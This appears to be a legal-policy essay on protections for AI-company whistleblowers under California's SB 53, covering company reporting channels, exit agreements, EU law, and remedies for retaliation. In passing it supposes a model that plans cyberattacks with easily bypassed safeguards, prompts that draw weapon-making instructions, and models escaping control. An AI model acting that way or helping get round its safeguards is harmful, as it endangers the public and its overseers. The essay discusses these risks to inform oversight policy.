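People who report internally have good reason to hide their names. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites SEC data showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their companies, as had the people in 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented. These figures describe different groups, so they don't measure how much risk an internal report adds. But an employer can hardly punish someone for a report to the SEC that it doesn't know about.

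SB 53 requires only that a covered employee can report "anonymously". The company does not have to show that it cannot identify the employee, and, as LawAI notes, the law does not explicitly bar it from trying. The Right-to-Warn letter called for a stronger protection, a "verifiably anonymous" process.

Such a process would need several things that SB 53 does not require. An outside organisation would have to run the system and keep the records of when and from where people logged in, under a contract that denied the company access to those records. Workers would need to reach it from their own phones, without a company account. Experts independent of the company would have to inspect the system and publish their findings. The technology already exists. Many newsrooms receive documents through SecureDrop, free software that hides a source's internet address and whose code anyone can inspect.

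OpenAI tells staff that if they report anonymously through its hotline, the Integrity Line, it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". This is stronger than a promise not to look, but staff have only OpenAI's word for it, and the statement does not mention traces they might leave on a company laptop or network.

If only five people saw the engineer's results, the company can infer that one of them probably wrote the report, even if the software hides her name. She could leave out the details, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. LawAI thinks companies can probably identify internal reporters, especially if only covered employees may use the channel. Opening it to all staff helps hide someone who reports a widely known problem, but it does little for the engineer.

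A rule against trying to identify reporters would help her more. OpenAI has a related rule for staff in the European Union. Unless the law requires it, the company will not reveal a reporter's identity, or details from which others could deduce it, to anyone except authorised personnel without the reporter's explicit consent. AIWI points out that this requirement appears only in the policy's EU appendix, so an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco does not have the promise in writing.

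Anonymity can also weaken a later lawsuit. If the company correctly guesses that the engineer wrote the report and dismisses her, she has to show that the report was the reason, and the company can reply that it had no way of knowing she wrote it.

A company can send the monthly updates to an anonymous reporter through a private mailbox, as hotlines usually do. The reporter gets a case number and a password, and logs in to read the company's messages. OpenAI says that it can communicate with anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line, and that they may refuse a request to meet. However, each login could leave a trace, and each answer to an investigator's question may narrow down who could have written the report.

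### OpenAI's Integrity Line

SB 53 requires a company to provide a channel but not to publish the channel's rules, so a company that has published nothing may still be complying. OpenAI has published the most. Its policy of 12 January 2026 is open to employees, interns, agents and contract workers, a much wider group than SB 53's covered employees. OpenAI asks contract workers to go to their own employer first about non-emergencies that do not involve OpenAI employees.

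OpenAI's compliance team runs the line. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had earlier criticised the company for running its channels through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. AIWI considers the change partial progress because it is still unclear how independent the compliance team is from the lawyers and executives.

The team would probably treat the engineer's report as an "AI Safety Concern". It would consult experts and check whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation, and promises only to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended. Reports of misconduct get a fuller process, with an update within 30 days in most cases. OpenAI lists a breach of its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, even though breaking a published safety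 framework can violate SB 53. A covered employee who reports such a breach through the channel is entitled to monthly updates, however OpenAI classifies the report.

Under OpenAI's policy, the team may pass a safety concern to senior leaders, an internal advisory group or the board's safety committee "as appropriate". SB 53, however, requires the quarterly report to go to officers and directors. AIWI compared the policy with the statute in January 2026 and found no explicit commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports, the required notice to employees, or a separate route for reports about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these in practice, and the law binds it even if the policy omits them.

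OpenAI does not limit who may use the line, and AIWI also took this as a sign that the company treats all its employees as covered. That reading is generous, because a company can open its hotline to everyone and still argue in court that an accountant was never responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents.

### Anthropic's channel

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, it covers employees and board members, and seemingly also research partners and outside evaluators, whom SB 53 leaves out. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, a commercial hotline service, to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer himself go to the company's president. Because the officer oversees the scaling policy, many other reports may concern decisions he took part in, even if they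 do not accuse him of anything.

It is also unclear whether this channel covers everything SB 53 requires. In July 2026 Anthropic described it as a channel specifically for potential violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls voluntary. Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. The law requires an anonymous channel for reports that the company has broken that framework, and for reports of a catastrophic danger even when no policy has been broken. Anthropic may accept these reports elsewhere, because it has unpublished policies for other kinds of misconduct, but its public list of channels for safety concerns includes no other anonymous one.

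### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI. The governance section of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but describes no channel for staff. AIWI also cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, which ranked Google in the bottom three. That evaluation predates SB 53 and covered Google rather than its AI laboratory.

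Meta answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index called the scores for Meta's whistleblowing policy "reasonable" but said the company's suppression of dissent undermined them. Workers considering a job at Meta can read this assessment but not the policy itself.

xAI has disclosed very little. In Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), it answered that it had a non-public policy and added that this applied only to xAI employees. It was not among the companies that answered the 2026 survey. xAI (2025) declared that its safety framework complied with SB 53, but the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 omits that statement. In the newer version, xAI (2026) lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of incidents, and anonymous reporting channels among the tools it may use to monitor models after release. It does not explain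 how an employee would use either.

The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If that is right, very few people there may count as covered employees, and the company could easily guess who wrote a report.

None of the channels that companies have described passes reports to a regulator or an independent expert body. OpenAI tells staff they may go to outside authorities without informing the company first. It names the state Attorney General's hotline as a place to report breaches of SB 53 and "potentially catastrophic safety issues", but workers have to make those reports themselves.

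### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

On 30 July 2025, AIWI began a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. According to WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblowing organisations, OpenAI was the only frontier company that had done so at the time. More than 35 signatories joined the campaign. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

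AIWI argues that whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets, and a competitor seems unlikely to gain much from reading one. If a policy were public, workers could study it at home or show it to a lawyer without the company noticing. Even a good policy may work badly in practice, so AIWI also asks companies to publish how many reports they receive, what happened as a result, how many people complained of retaliation, and how satisfied the reporters were.

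AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI found no major AI company that published such figures. In a review with METR, Anthropic informally shared some information about the use of its whistleblowing system, and it has committed to monitoring the system. The figures would need careful reading, because a company with no reports may have no problems or its staff may not trust the channel. SB 53 already requires each large frontier developer to share the reports and its responses with its directors every quarter, so publishing a yearly count would take little extra work.

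## Can a company still stop a worker from warning the public?

In most cases, a company can still stop a worker from warning the public. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent covered employees from reporting to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers. But the statute does not mention journalists, independent experts or the public, so a company can still make its staff promise not to warn them, and can usually dismiss someone who does. Nothing in the text protects covered employees who "warn the public", although Tech Policy Press describes SB 53 as doing so. LawAI points out that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent.

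### What SB 53 changes in a contract

Under section 1107.1(a), a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Because the ban covers enforcement, it also applies to contracts signed before 2026. A company would break the law if it used a 2023 confidentiality agreement to stop a safety researcher from writing to the Attorney General today.

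Under section 1107.1(b), a company may not "enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report that section 1102.5 protects, such as a report of fraud. The subsection does not also bar enforcing such contracts, so it does little about older ones.

Neither rule covers other employees. If an accountant's contract forbids her from reporting a violation of SB 53, she can challenge it only with the uncertain arguments workers had before 2026.

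It is also unclear when a contract "prevents" a report. Many confidentiality clauses never mention regulators. A worker would argue that such a clause forbids every disclosure, including one to the Attorney General, while the company would reply that everyone knows a contract gives way to the law. The SEC's rule avoids this argument because it also covers contracts that merely impede people from contacting the agency. SB 53 must be construed liberally, which favours the worker, but no court appears to have decided the point.

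SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If a defence contract barred a developer's staff from telling state officials about a project, a safety researcher on that project might have to go to a federal authority instead.

### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement under SB 53

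Suppose a frontier developer gave a departing safety researcher the exit agreement that OpenAI used in 2024. In a redacted copy, OpenAI (2024), the agreement takes effect on the employee's last day or when both sides have signed, whichever is later. The company could therefore argue that its contract was with a former employee, whom SB 53 does not mention. If a court agreed, she could lose before it considered any particular clause. She would answer that the company gave her the agreement because of her job, and that the ban would be pointless if a company could avoid it by waiting a day. Her reading is more sensible, but the statute does not settle the question.

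If she won that argument, SB 53 would still leave most of the ban on criticism in force. The clause forbade disparaging statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". SB 53 would make the clause unlawful only where it stopped her from reporting to an official, and the agreement already let her give information in a claim, hearing or investigation before a state or federal agency. That exception may not cover a first tip, made before any investigation exists, but a company could fix this with one sentence and still forbid her to criticise it in a newspaper for the rest of her life. She might argue that she had calculated her warning to protect people rather than to harm the company's reputation, but few people would want to risk their savings on that argument.

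The agreement also barred her from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with its investors, staff and suppliers. Telling an investor that a model was dangerous might breach this clause, and SB 53 does not protect reports to investors.

The ban on revealing the agreement would also survive in part. Signers could discuss its terms with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but were liable if one of those people told anyone else. Under SB 53, the company could still stop a covered employee from showing the document to a journalist, but not from showing it to the Attorney General as evidence that the company broke the law.

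SB 53 has its greatest effect on confidential information. The OpenAI agreement forbade the employee to disclose any without written consent from the company's chief operating officer, and it defined confidential information as everything from trade secrets to staffing and "philosophies". It made an exception for government agencies, but that might not have covered the confidentiality agreement she signed when she joined, which remained in force. Under SB 53, a covered employee can take confidential test results to the Attorney General without permission if she reasonably believes they show a catastrophic danger or a violation, but the company can still forbid her to publish them.

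SB 53 probably does not prohibit OpenAI's condition that employees sign a release to keep their vested units, because a promise not to sue is different from a promise not to speak. The agreement also let the company recover the units and its legal costs if the employee later broke it. Taking back the units because a covered employee had made a protected report would be unlawful. An employee who lost them for giving an interview would need to rely on another law.

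By signing the release, she could also give up a claim under SB 53. The release covered whistleblowing claims, so if the company had demoted her in March for making a report and she signed in June, she would probably lose the right to sue over the demotion. Disputes about the agreement went to a private arbitrator rather than a court. OpenAI's *Applicant Arbitration Agreement* also sends whistleblowing and retaliation claims to arbitration, and Tech Policy Press notes that SB 53 permits such agreements. Reporters can attend a trial and read the evidence, but they have no right to attend an arbitration.

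Even an unenforceable clause can keep people quiet. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Beth Barnes wrote that she later received legal advice that the whole agreement she had signed was unlikely to be enforceable. She had assumed it did not cover reasonable criticism, and she said fear of losing money had not affected her decisions. But she thought having signed probably had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to trust her to keep her agreements and protect confidential information.

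### California's other limits on silence

Since 2022, section 12964.5 of California's Government Code has restricted what any employer can put in an exit agreement. The agreement may not forbid a worker to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace, and any clause that limits what she can say about workplace conditions must state that she may still discuss conduct she has reason to believe is unlawful. The rule covers employees in every job and does not limit whom they may tell.

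OpenAI's 2024 agreement therefore appears to have been defective even before SB 53. It made exceptions for sexual harassment, rights under federal labour law and legally required disclosures, but not for unlawful conduct in general. Its seven-day deadline was probably lawful, since the section requires only five business days.

Section 12964.5 may now help workers speak publicly about a breach of SB 53. If a developer published a misleading claim about catastrophic risk, a departing engineer could argue that she may tell a newspaper, even if her exit agreement forbids it. The company would reply that a false statement on a website is not an act "in the workplace". The section gives harassment and discrimination as examples but also covers any other conduct that the employee reasonably believes is unlawful, which supports her argument. It still allows employers to protect confidential information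 that does not involve unlawful acts, so it would not let her publish evidence of a danger that breaks no law.

The state's restrictions on settlements are narrower. Section 1001 of the Code of Civil Procedure stops the parties to a lawsuit from agreeing to hide the facts of a harassment or discrimination claim, or of retaliation for reporting such conduct. It does not cover retaliation for reporting a dangerous model. A safety researcher who settles a lawsuit over her dismissal could therefore have to promise not to discuss the facts in public, though SB 53 should still let her report to the Attorney General if she counts as a covered employee.

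Section 232.5 of the Labor Code bars employers from making workers sign away the right to disclose their working conditions, or from punishing workers who disclose them. The section does not limit whom workers may tell, but it does not permit them to disclose trade secrets or proprietary information. A tester could perhaps tell a reporter that her team had two days to examine a new model and worked through both nights. If she also revealed what the tests found, the section would probably no longer protect her.

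### Federal labour law in 2026

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions. Thompson Coburn (2026) explains that it covers workers without a union but not supervisors, so a researcher who manages a team may have no rights under it.

In the 2023 case *McLaren Macomb*, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, held that an employer breaks the law by offering a severance agreement that makes employees broadly waive these rights, even if the employee never signs it (NLRB, *Board Rules that Employers May Not Offer Severance Agreements*, 2023). The case concerned a hospital whose agreement contained broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses.

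*McLaren Macomb* may not last. The board applied the decision in April 2026 because it lacked the three votes traditionally needed to overturn a precedent, according to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026). In August a third Republican joined the board, and its General Counsel, Crystal Carey, who decides which cases to prosecute, listed its severance agreement rulings among those she would challenge. National Law Review's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026) reports that she had already filed a brief asking the board to overrule the decision. The new majority overturned its first precedent in September, but that case was about workers' offensive outbursts, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Restores Employer-Friendly Discipline Standard For Worker Outbursts* (2026). On 19 November, The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal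 Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) advised employers that precedents such as *McLaren Macomb* remain binding until the board replaces them.

Mondaq's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Further Guidance On Employer-Friendly Priorities* (2026) reports that Carey would treat a severance agreement as void only if it explicitly waives rights under the act. OpenAI's agreement explicitly preserved those rights, so it would probably pass her test. She might still reject some bans on criticism. In one brief, the NLRB General Counsel asks the board to overturn *McLaren Macomb* but still calls the non-disparagement clause in that case unlawful.

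The test that *McLaren Macomb* replaced might have been harder on OpenAI than on the hospital. According to the Sixth Circuit's decision in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024), a judge applying that test had approved the hospital's agreement because it was voluntary, was offered only to departing workers and did not affect benefits they had already earned. OpenAI could not have relied on the same reasons because it put vested equity at risk.

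Whichever test applies, labour law protects talk about working conditions, but a warning that a model could help someone attack a power station is about public safety. The law might make a company remove an overly broad clause, which would free its staff to criticise it on any subject. But it would do little for a researcher whom the company fires for giving such a warning.

### The case for protecting a public warning

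The right-to-warn letter asked companies not to punish workers who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed. As an argument for a law, the case has five steps:

1. Some AI models could seriously harm people who have no connection with the company, and those people cannot prepare for a danger they don't know about.
2. Sometimes only the company's workers know about it.
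3. The managers and officials to whom they may report will sometimes fail to act.
4. When that happens, publicity can still lead the company to change course, or lead legislators to intervene.
5. Few workers will go public if it may cost them their job and savings.

If all five steps are true, a law that protects only confidential reports will allow some preventable harms. The steps about official failure and the power of publicity are the easiest to dispute.

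LawAI gives good reasons to expect that officials will fail to act on warnings. California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and no federal body has taken charge of catastrophic AI risk. In a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Ganz and Koch cite, every respondent from a frontier company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Respondents may have been unusually distrustful. The Attorney General did sue OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, but in that case he could allege breaches of existing law.

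A report to the Attorney General may also never become public. No one can obtain it through a public records request, and the yearly summary that the Attorney General must produce from 2027 will be anonymised. The act does not require him to warn people the model might hurt.

The OpenAI exit agreements are the best evidence that publicity works. Internal processes had left the threat to departing employees' equity in place since 2019, and OpenAI withdrew it within a week of the first news report. But that problem was easy to understand, and the company could fix it by sending a memo. A warning about an unreleased model would be harder for the public to judge and far more expensive for the company to act on.

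### Secrets, dangerous details and false alarms

Companies object most strongly to losing their trade secrets. An official can read a confidential report and keep the secret, but publication destroys it for good, even if the worker turns out to be wrong. A law could reduce the damage by protecting only disclosures of what the public needs to know. A worker could then say that a model had failed a named safety test without explaining how the company trained it. Companies are already expected to do something similar under SB 53 when they redact their safety documents.

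Barnes also supports a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, under which companies would mark certain public statements and let employees anonymously attach caveats or contradictions that everyone could see. If a company broke a promise to pause development at a certain danger level, staff could signal this without releasing documents or revealing its secrets. Readers would learn only that somebody disagreed, and the system would depend on the company running it honestly.

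A researcher who publishes the exact prompts that get weapon-making instructions out of a model helps people who would misuse it. When the Legislature exempted reports from public records law, it found that disclosure could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". These risks are a strong reason to withhold protection from anyone who publishes working instructions for an attack, but not from someone who only says that the model provides them. Computer security researchers have long handled a similar problem by telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing after a fixed period, often 90 days. The deadline gives the maker time to repair the flaw and a reason not to ignore it. An AI model may be harder to repair, so the same period might not suit every case.

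False alarms could also do lasting damage. A researcher might misread a test, and a frightening headline would reach many more people than the correction. If this happened often, the public might ignore a true warning. The law could require strong evidence before publication. It could also require workers to report privately first, which would give colleagues and officials a chance to find the mistake, though some errors would get through because a company might ignore the report.

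Regulators should usually be better than newspaper readers at judging a worker's warning, because they can demand the full test results, compare companies and ask experts to check the work. This is the best argument against an unrestricted right to publish. It would also be a good reason for workers to stop at the regulator if California had one with the staff and powers to handle dangers that break no law, but the state has not yet created one. Until it does, workers can reasonably be required to go to officials first, but not to stay silent when the officials cannot act.

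### The European rule

The European Union already has a rule of this kind. Its Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. A person who reveals a breach to the public is protected in any of three situations:

- She has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting inside the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
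- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or has little prospect of success, for instance because officials are colluding with the company or someone may destroy the evidence.

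The worker must also reasonably believe that her information is true. The Directive overrides confidentiality agreements if she reasonably believes that the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach, and it makes disclosing a trade secret lawful on the same conditions. Workers cannot sign these rights away. The Directive also covers former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers' staff, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work.

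The Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, since 2 August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including major accidents and large-scale cyberattacks, and to report serious incidents. Unlike SB 53's danger test, the Directive does not require a worker to predict more than 50 victims from one event.

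Suppose the engineer whose model plans cyberattacks on critical infrastructure works in Dublin, and her company releases the model with safeguards that users can easily get around. There may be no California law against the release, but the AI Act requires the company to reduce the risk, so she can reasonably believe that it has broken EU law. She reports the release to the authority in September 2026. If the authority has not taken appropriate action by the end of December, she can go to a newspaper and reveal as much of her test results as people need to understand the breach. Disclosing the prompts that defeat the safeguards would be hard to justify. If she reasonably believes that an attack is imminent, she does not have to wait.

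The deadline makes it easier to tell when other routes have failed, a point the right-to-warn letter left vague. Workers and officials may still disagree about what counts as "appropriate". If the authority investigated and found the safeguards adequate, the engineer would probably have to accept its judgment unless she could show an imminent danger. Her company's decision to ignore her would not bind her in the same way. Her protection would also depend on Irish law, because each country implements the directive through its own laws, and these differ.

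### What a worker in California gains from it

In November 2025 the European Commission opened a channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act to its AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models. People can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and use an encrypted inbox to answer follow-up questions. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use the channel if they have no expert alternative at home.

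The channel would let the engineer in San Francisco reach a regulator with power over her employer. American developers that offer their models in Europe must obey the AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them for breaches. It can also demand documents and run its own tests on a model.

A worker in San Francisco who reported to the EU's AI Office would have little protection at home. The AI Office is not on SB 53's list of recipients, because "federal authority" means an American one. Section 1102.5 does not expressly exclude foreign agencies, but it covers only violations of American law. If the same facts also showed a breach of SB 53, she could argue that section 1102.5 covered her report, but relying on that argument would put her job at risk. The Directive requires EU countries to forbid retaliation, but a dispute over a dismissal in San Francisco would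 normally go to a California court or arbitrator, who would apply American law.

The risk is greater if the report contains trade secrets. The federal immunity for disclosing them in confidence does not cover reports to foreign officials, and federal law punishes trade secret theft more severely when it is done for the benefit of a foreign government. A prosecution over a safety report to a European regulator seems unlikely, but the engineer should see a lawyer before she sends any documents.

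She would be safer reporting the danger to the Attorney General, if she counts as a covered employee, and sending the AI Office only what the company has already published. If the company has staff in Dublin who can see the same test results through their own work, one of them could report them to the AI Office with the Directive's protection and, if nothing happened, take them to the press.

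## What happens after a report, and what if the worker is punished?

A report to California's Attorney General can lead to a lawsuit if the developer has broken the law. Otherwise, the report may have no effect, because no state office has a clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law. A worker whose employer retaliates usually has to bring her own case, although the rules of proof favour her.

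### What the Attorney General can do

Suppose the engineer whose model plans cyberattacks calls the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, requires the office to refer her call to the appropriate government authority and to keep everything she says, including her name and her employer's, confidential during the initial review. The section has no such rule for later stages or for reports sent by letter or email. It sets no deadline and does not entitle her to hear the outcome. If she had used her company's internal channel, the company would have to give her monthly updates.

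If she reports a breach of SB 53, the appropriate authority is the Attorney General, because only he can sue for the act's penalties. He can demand documents, as Rob Bonta did with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in. He can then ask a court to fine a large frontier developer, with the amount depending on how serious the violation was. SB 53 doesn't provide for orders to withdraw a model or correct a statement, so for those he would probably have to use the Unfair Competition Law, which lets him ask a court to stop unlawful business practices.

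A covered employee may also use the hotline to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but it is hard to say which authority should handle it. As enacted, SB 53 lets the Attorney General send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. A legislative hearing or a call from the Governor's office might persuade a company to delay a release, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to require a delay. Bonta's nuisance suit against OpenAI did not depend on a breach of SB 53, but he brought it after a break-in, and a court would probably be more reluctant to block a release because of a worker's forecast.

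Before forwarding a report, the Attorney General must weigh risks such as those to trade secrets and national security, but does not have to weigh the risk to the worker's confidentiality.

### What the public can find out

SB 53 exempts the engineer's report from the California Public Records Act if she is a covered employee, but the exemption does not mention reports by other employees. An accountant who reports that her company misled the public about catastrophic risk would have to rely on the general exemption for the Attorney General's complaint and investigation files, which would probably keep her report private too. The Public Records Act does not govern the Legislature or federal agencies, so different disclosure rules would apply if the Attorney General sent them a report.

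From 2027, the Attorney General must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that he has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise a worker's confidentiality or a developer's trade secrets. Only a handful of companies are frontier developers, so if he receives two or three reports in a year, almost any detail could identify the company or the worker. He might then publish little more than the number of reports. SB 53 does not require him to say what he did about them or how many of the workers lost their jobs.

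### Is the state ready?

Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Ganz and Koch think SB 53's most important effect may be forcing the state to build such expertise. If a worker reports that a model could help make a biological weapon, somebody in Bonta's office has to understand the claim, find out whether it is true and decide what to do. It is unclear how many people Bonta has hired.

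The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, was not fully prepared when SB 53 took effect. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reported in early 2026 that the office had not yet released its reporting system and was only giving contact details on its website. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that the sorting of incoming incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined the office, so the state is recruiting at least some people who know the subject.

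Ganz and Koch hope that the office will set detailed requirements for companies' risk assessments, so that less depends on workers coming forward. They write that SB 53 gives it this power, but the text only clearly lets the office set up a way for companies to submit summaries. Companies write their own safety frameworks, which determine how they assess risk.

In an AI Whistleblower Initiative survey from before SB 53 took effect, every respondent doubted that officials would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people answered, so the figure could represent five people or several hundred. The question also combines doubts about whether officials understand AI with doubts about whether they have the power to help, so the answers don't show which doubt a respondent had in mind. SB 53 and Bonta's hiring could ease the worry about officials' understanding,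 but they do much less about the worry over their power.

### How a worker proves retaliation

A worker can sue a developer that retaliates against her, but outsiders cannot sue over the developer's other breaches of SB 53 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Section 1107.1(g), reproduced on FindLaw, uses the same two-step burden of proof as section 1102.5. The worker must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

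Suppose the engineer reports to the Attorney General in June and the company dismisses her in August for copying files to a personal laptop. She does not have to prove that the report was the main reason. She might point to a message in which her manager complained about the report, or to two colleagues who copied files in the same way and kept their jobs. She would also have to show that the company knew or suspected that she had reported, which is harder if she reported anonymously.

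If she succeeds, the company would need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, not just that she broke a rule. Such evidence could include an investigation of the laptop that began in May, or earlier dismissals for the same offence. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that a worker suing under section 1102.5 does not have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. SB 53 copies the wording of that rule almost exactly, so courts will probably read it the same way.

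### Getting the job back during the case

A lawsuit can take years, and a safety researcher who spends that time away from a frontier company will fall behind in her field. SB 53 therefore lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary injunction, which could order the company to take her back while the case continues. She can file in any county where the violation allegedly happened or where the company does business.

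The court must grant appropriate relief if the worker shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The court must also consider whether punishing her would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The order normally lasts until a court or agency decides the case, although the judge can set an earlier date. It does not stop the company from dismissing her for conduct unrelated to her claim, such as leaking secrets.

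In California, an appeal usually suspends an order that requires someone to do something, such as reinstating an employee. SB 53 exempts its injunctions from this rule, so a company cannot keep the engineer out of work simply by appealing. LawAI notes that employees outside the covered group can also seek injunctions if they suffer retaliation for reporting a violation of SB 53.

The order might restore her salary but not her old work. A company that distrusts an employee will resist giving her access to its unreleased models, and a judge may hesitate to order it. If she signed an arbitration agreement, a private arbitrator may decide the case, although California law allows her to ask a court for temporary relief if the arbitrator's later award would be worth little without it.

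### Lawyer's fees, damages and penalties

A court may order the company to pay the reasonable attorney's fees of a worker who wins, which makes it easier for workers to find a lawyer who will wait for payment. The fee rule does not let a company recover its costs from a worker who loses.

Lawyers disagree about whether SB 53 lets a punished worker recover lost money. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) says that relief is limited to injunctions and attorney's fees. LawAI expects that a worker who sues would be entitled to damages. Tech Policy Press notes that the statute does not spell out back pay, compensation or punitive damages.

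A punished worker's remedies probably depend on what she reported. If she reported a violation of law, section 1102.5 also protects her, and SB 53 adds to the remedies under other laws without replacing them. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations, an employer that violates section 1102.5 may have to reinstate the worker and pay her lost wages. If she reported only a danger that breaks no law, section 1102.5 does not apply, and section 1107.1 mentions only injunctions and fees.

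She could still bring the judge-made claim for a dismissal that violates public policy, which can lead to full compensation and sometimes punitive damages. That claim is stronger than it was in 2025 because the Legislature has now barred developers from punishing workers for such reports. It covers only dismissals, so it would not help a demoted worker.

The engineer's equity could be worth more than her lost salary. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* points out that SB 53 does not mention equity clawbacks. If a company fires the engineer for a protected report, a court awarding damages would have to decide whether to count the shares she would have earned during the case, and what shares in a private company are worth.

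If a company fires an employee for reporting that it misled the public about catastrophic risk, the state's penalty for the retaliation is at most $10,000. The misleading statement itself can bring a fine of up to $1 million, but that higher cap applies only to breaches of the transparency rules, such as failing to publish a framework or report an incident. For a company that only just counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue and $10,000 is 0.002%.

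LawAI calls the $10,000 penalty meagre and thinks any real deterrent will have to come from workers' lawsuits. The penalty may not even apply when a worker reported a danger that broke no law, because the Legislature attached it to section 1102.5 and put none in section 1107.1. The statute also sets no specific fine for a large developer that never creates an internal reporting channel.

### The executive who opposed adult content

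In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's plan to allow adult and sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissal, in an article whose opening appears in The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at the company, according to Landymore's *OpenAI fires safety exec opposed adult mode*.

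Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in Tech Policy Press that she was dismissed within weeks of raising objections, including concerns about child safety. They argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. Proving it is easier under California's rules than they suggest, because once a worker shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the employer has the heavier burden of proof. It is harder to say whether her objections were protected.

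They would probably fail SB 53's danger test. Harm to children from sexual content is serious, but it does not involve a weapon, a crime that a model commits without supervision or a model that escapes control. It would also be hard to attribute more than 50 serious injuries to a single incident. The violation test requires a breach of the transparency rules, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and no public account suggests that she alleged one.

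She would also have to show that she was a covered employee. If her team wrote the rules on how ChatGPT should handle requests about weapons or cyberattacks, she could argue that she was responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If it dealt only with matters such as sexual content, she probably was not covered. The timing also complicates her claim, because SB 53 took effect on 1 January and she probably raised at least some of her objections before then.

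Section 1102.5 would suit her better because it protects reports to managers. California restricts the distribution of sexual material to minors, so her report could qualify if she told her superiors that the safeguards would let children through and reasonably believed that this would break the law. Arguing only that the product was unwise or bad for users would not qualify.

If she had made a qualifying report, a court would look at when the male colleague complained, who investigated it, whether the investigators knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints. The public accounts do not include this information.

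### The October dismissals

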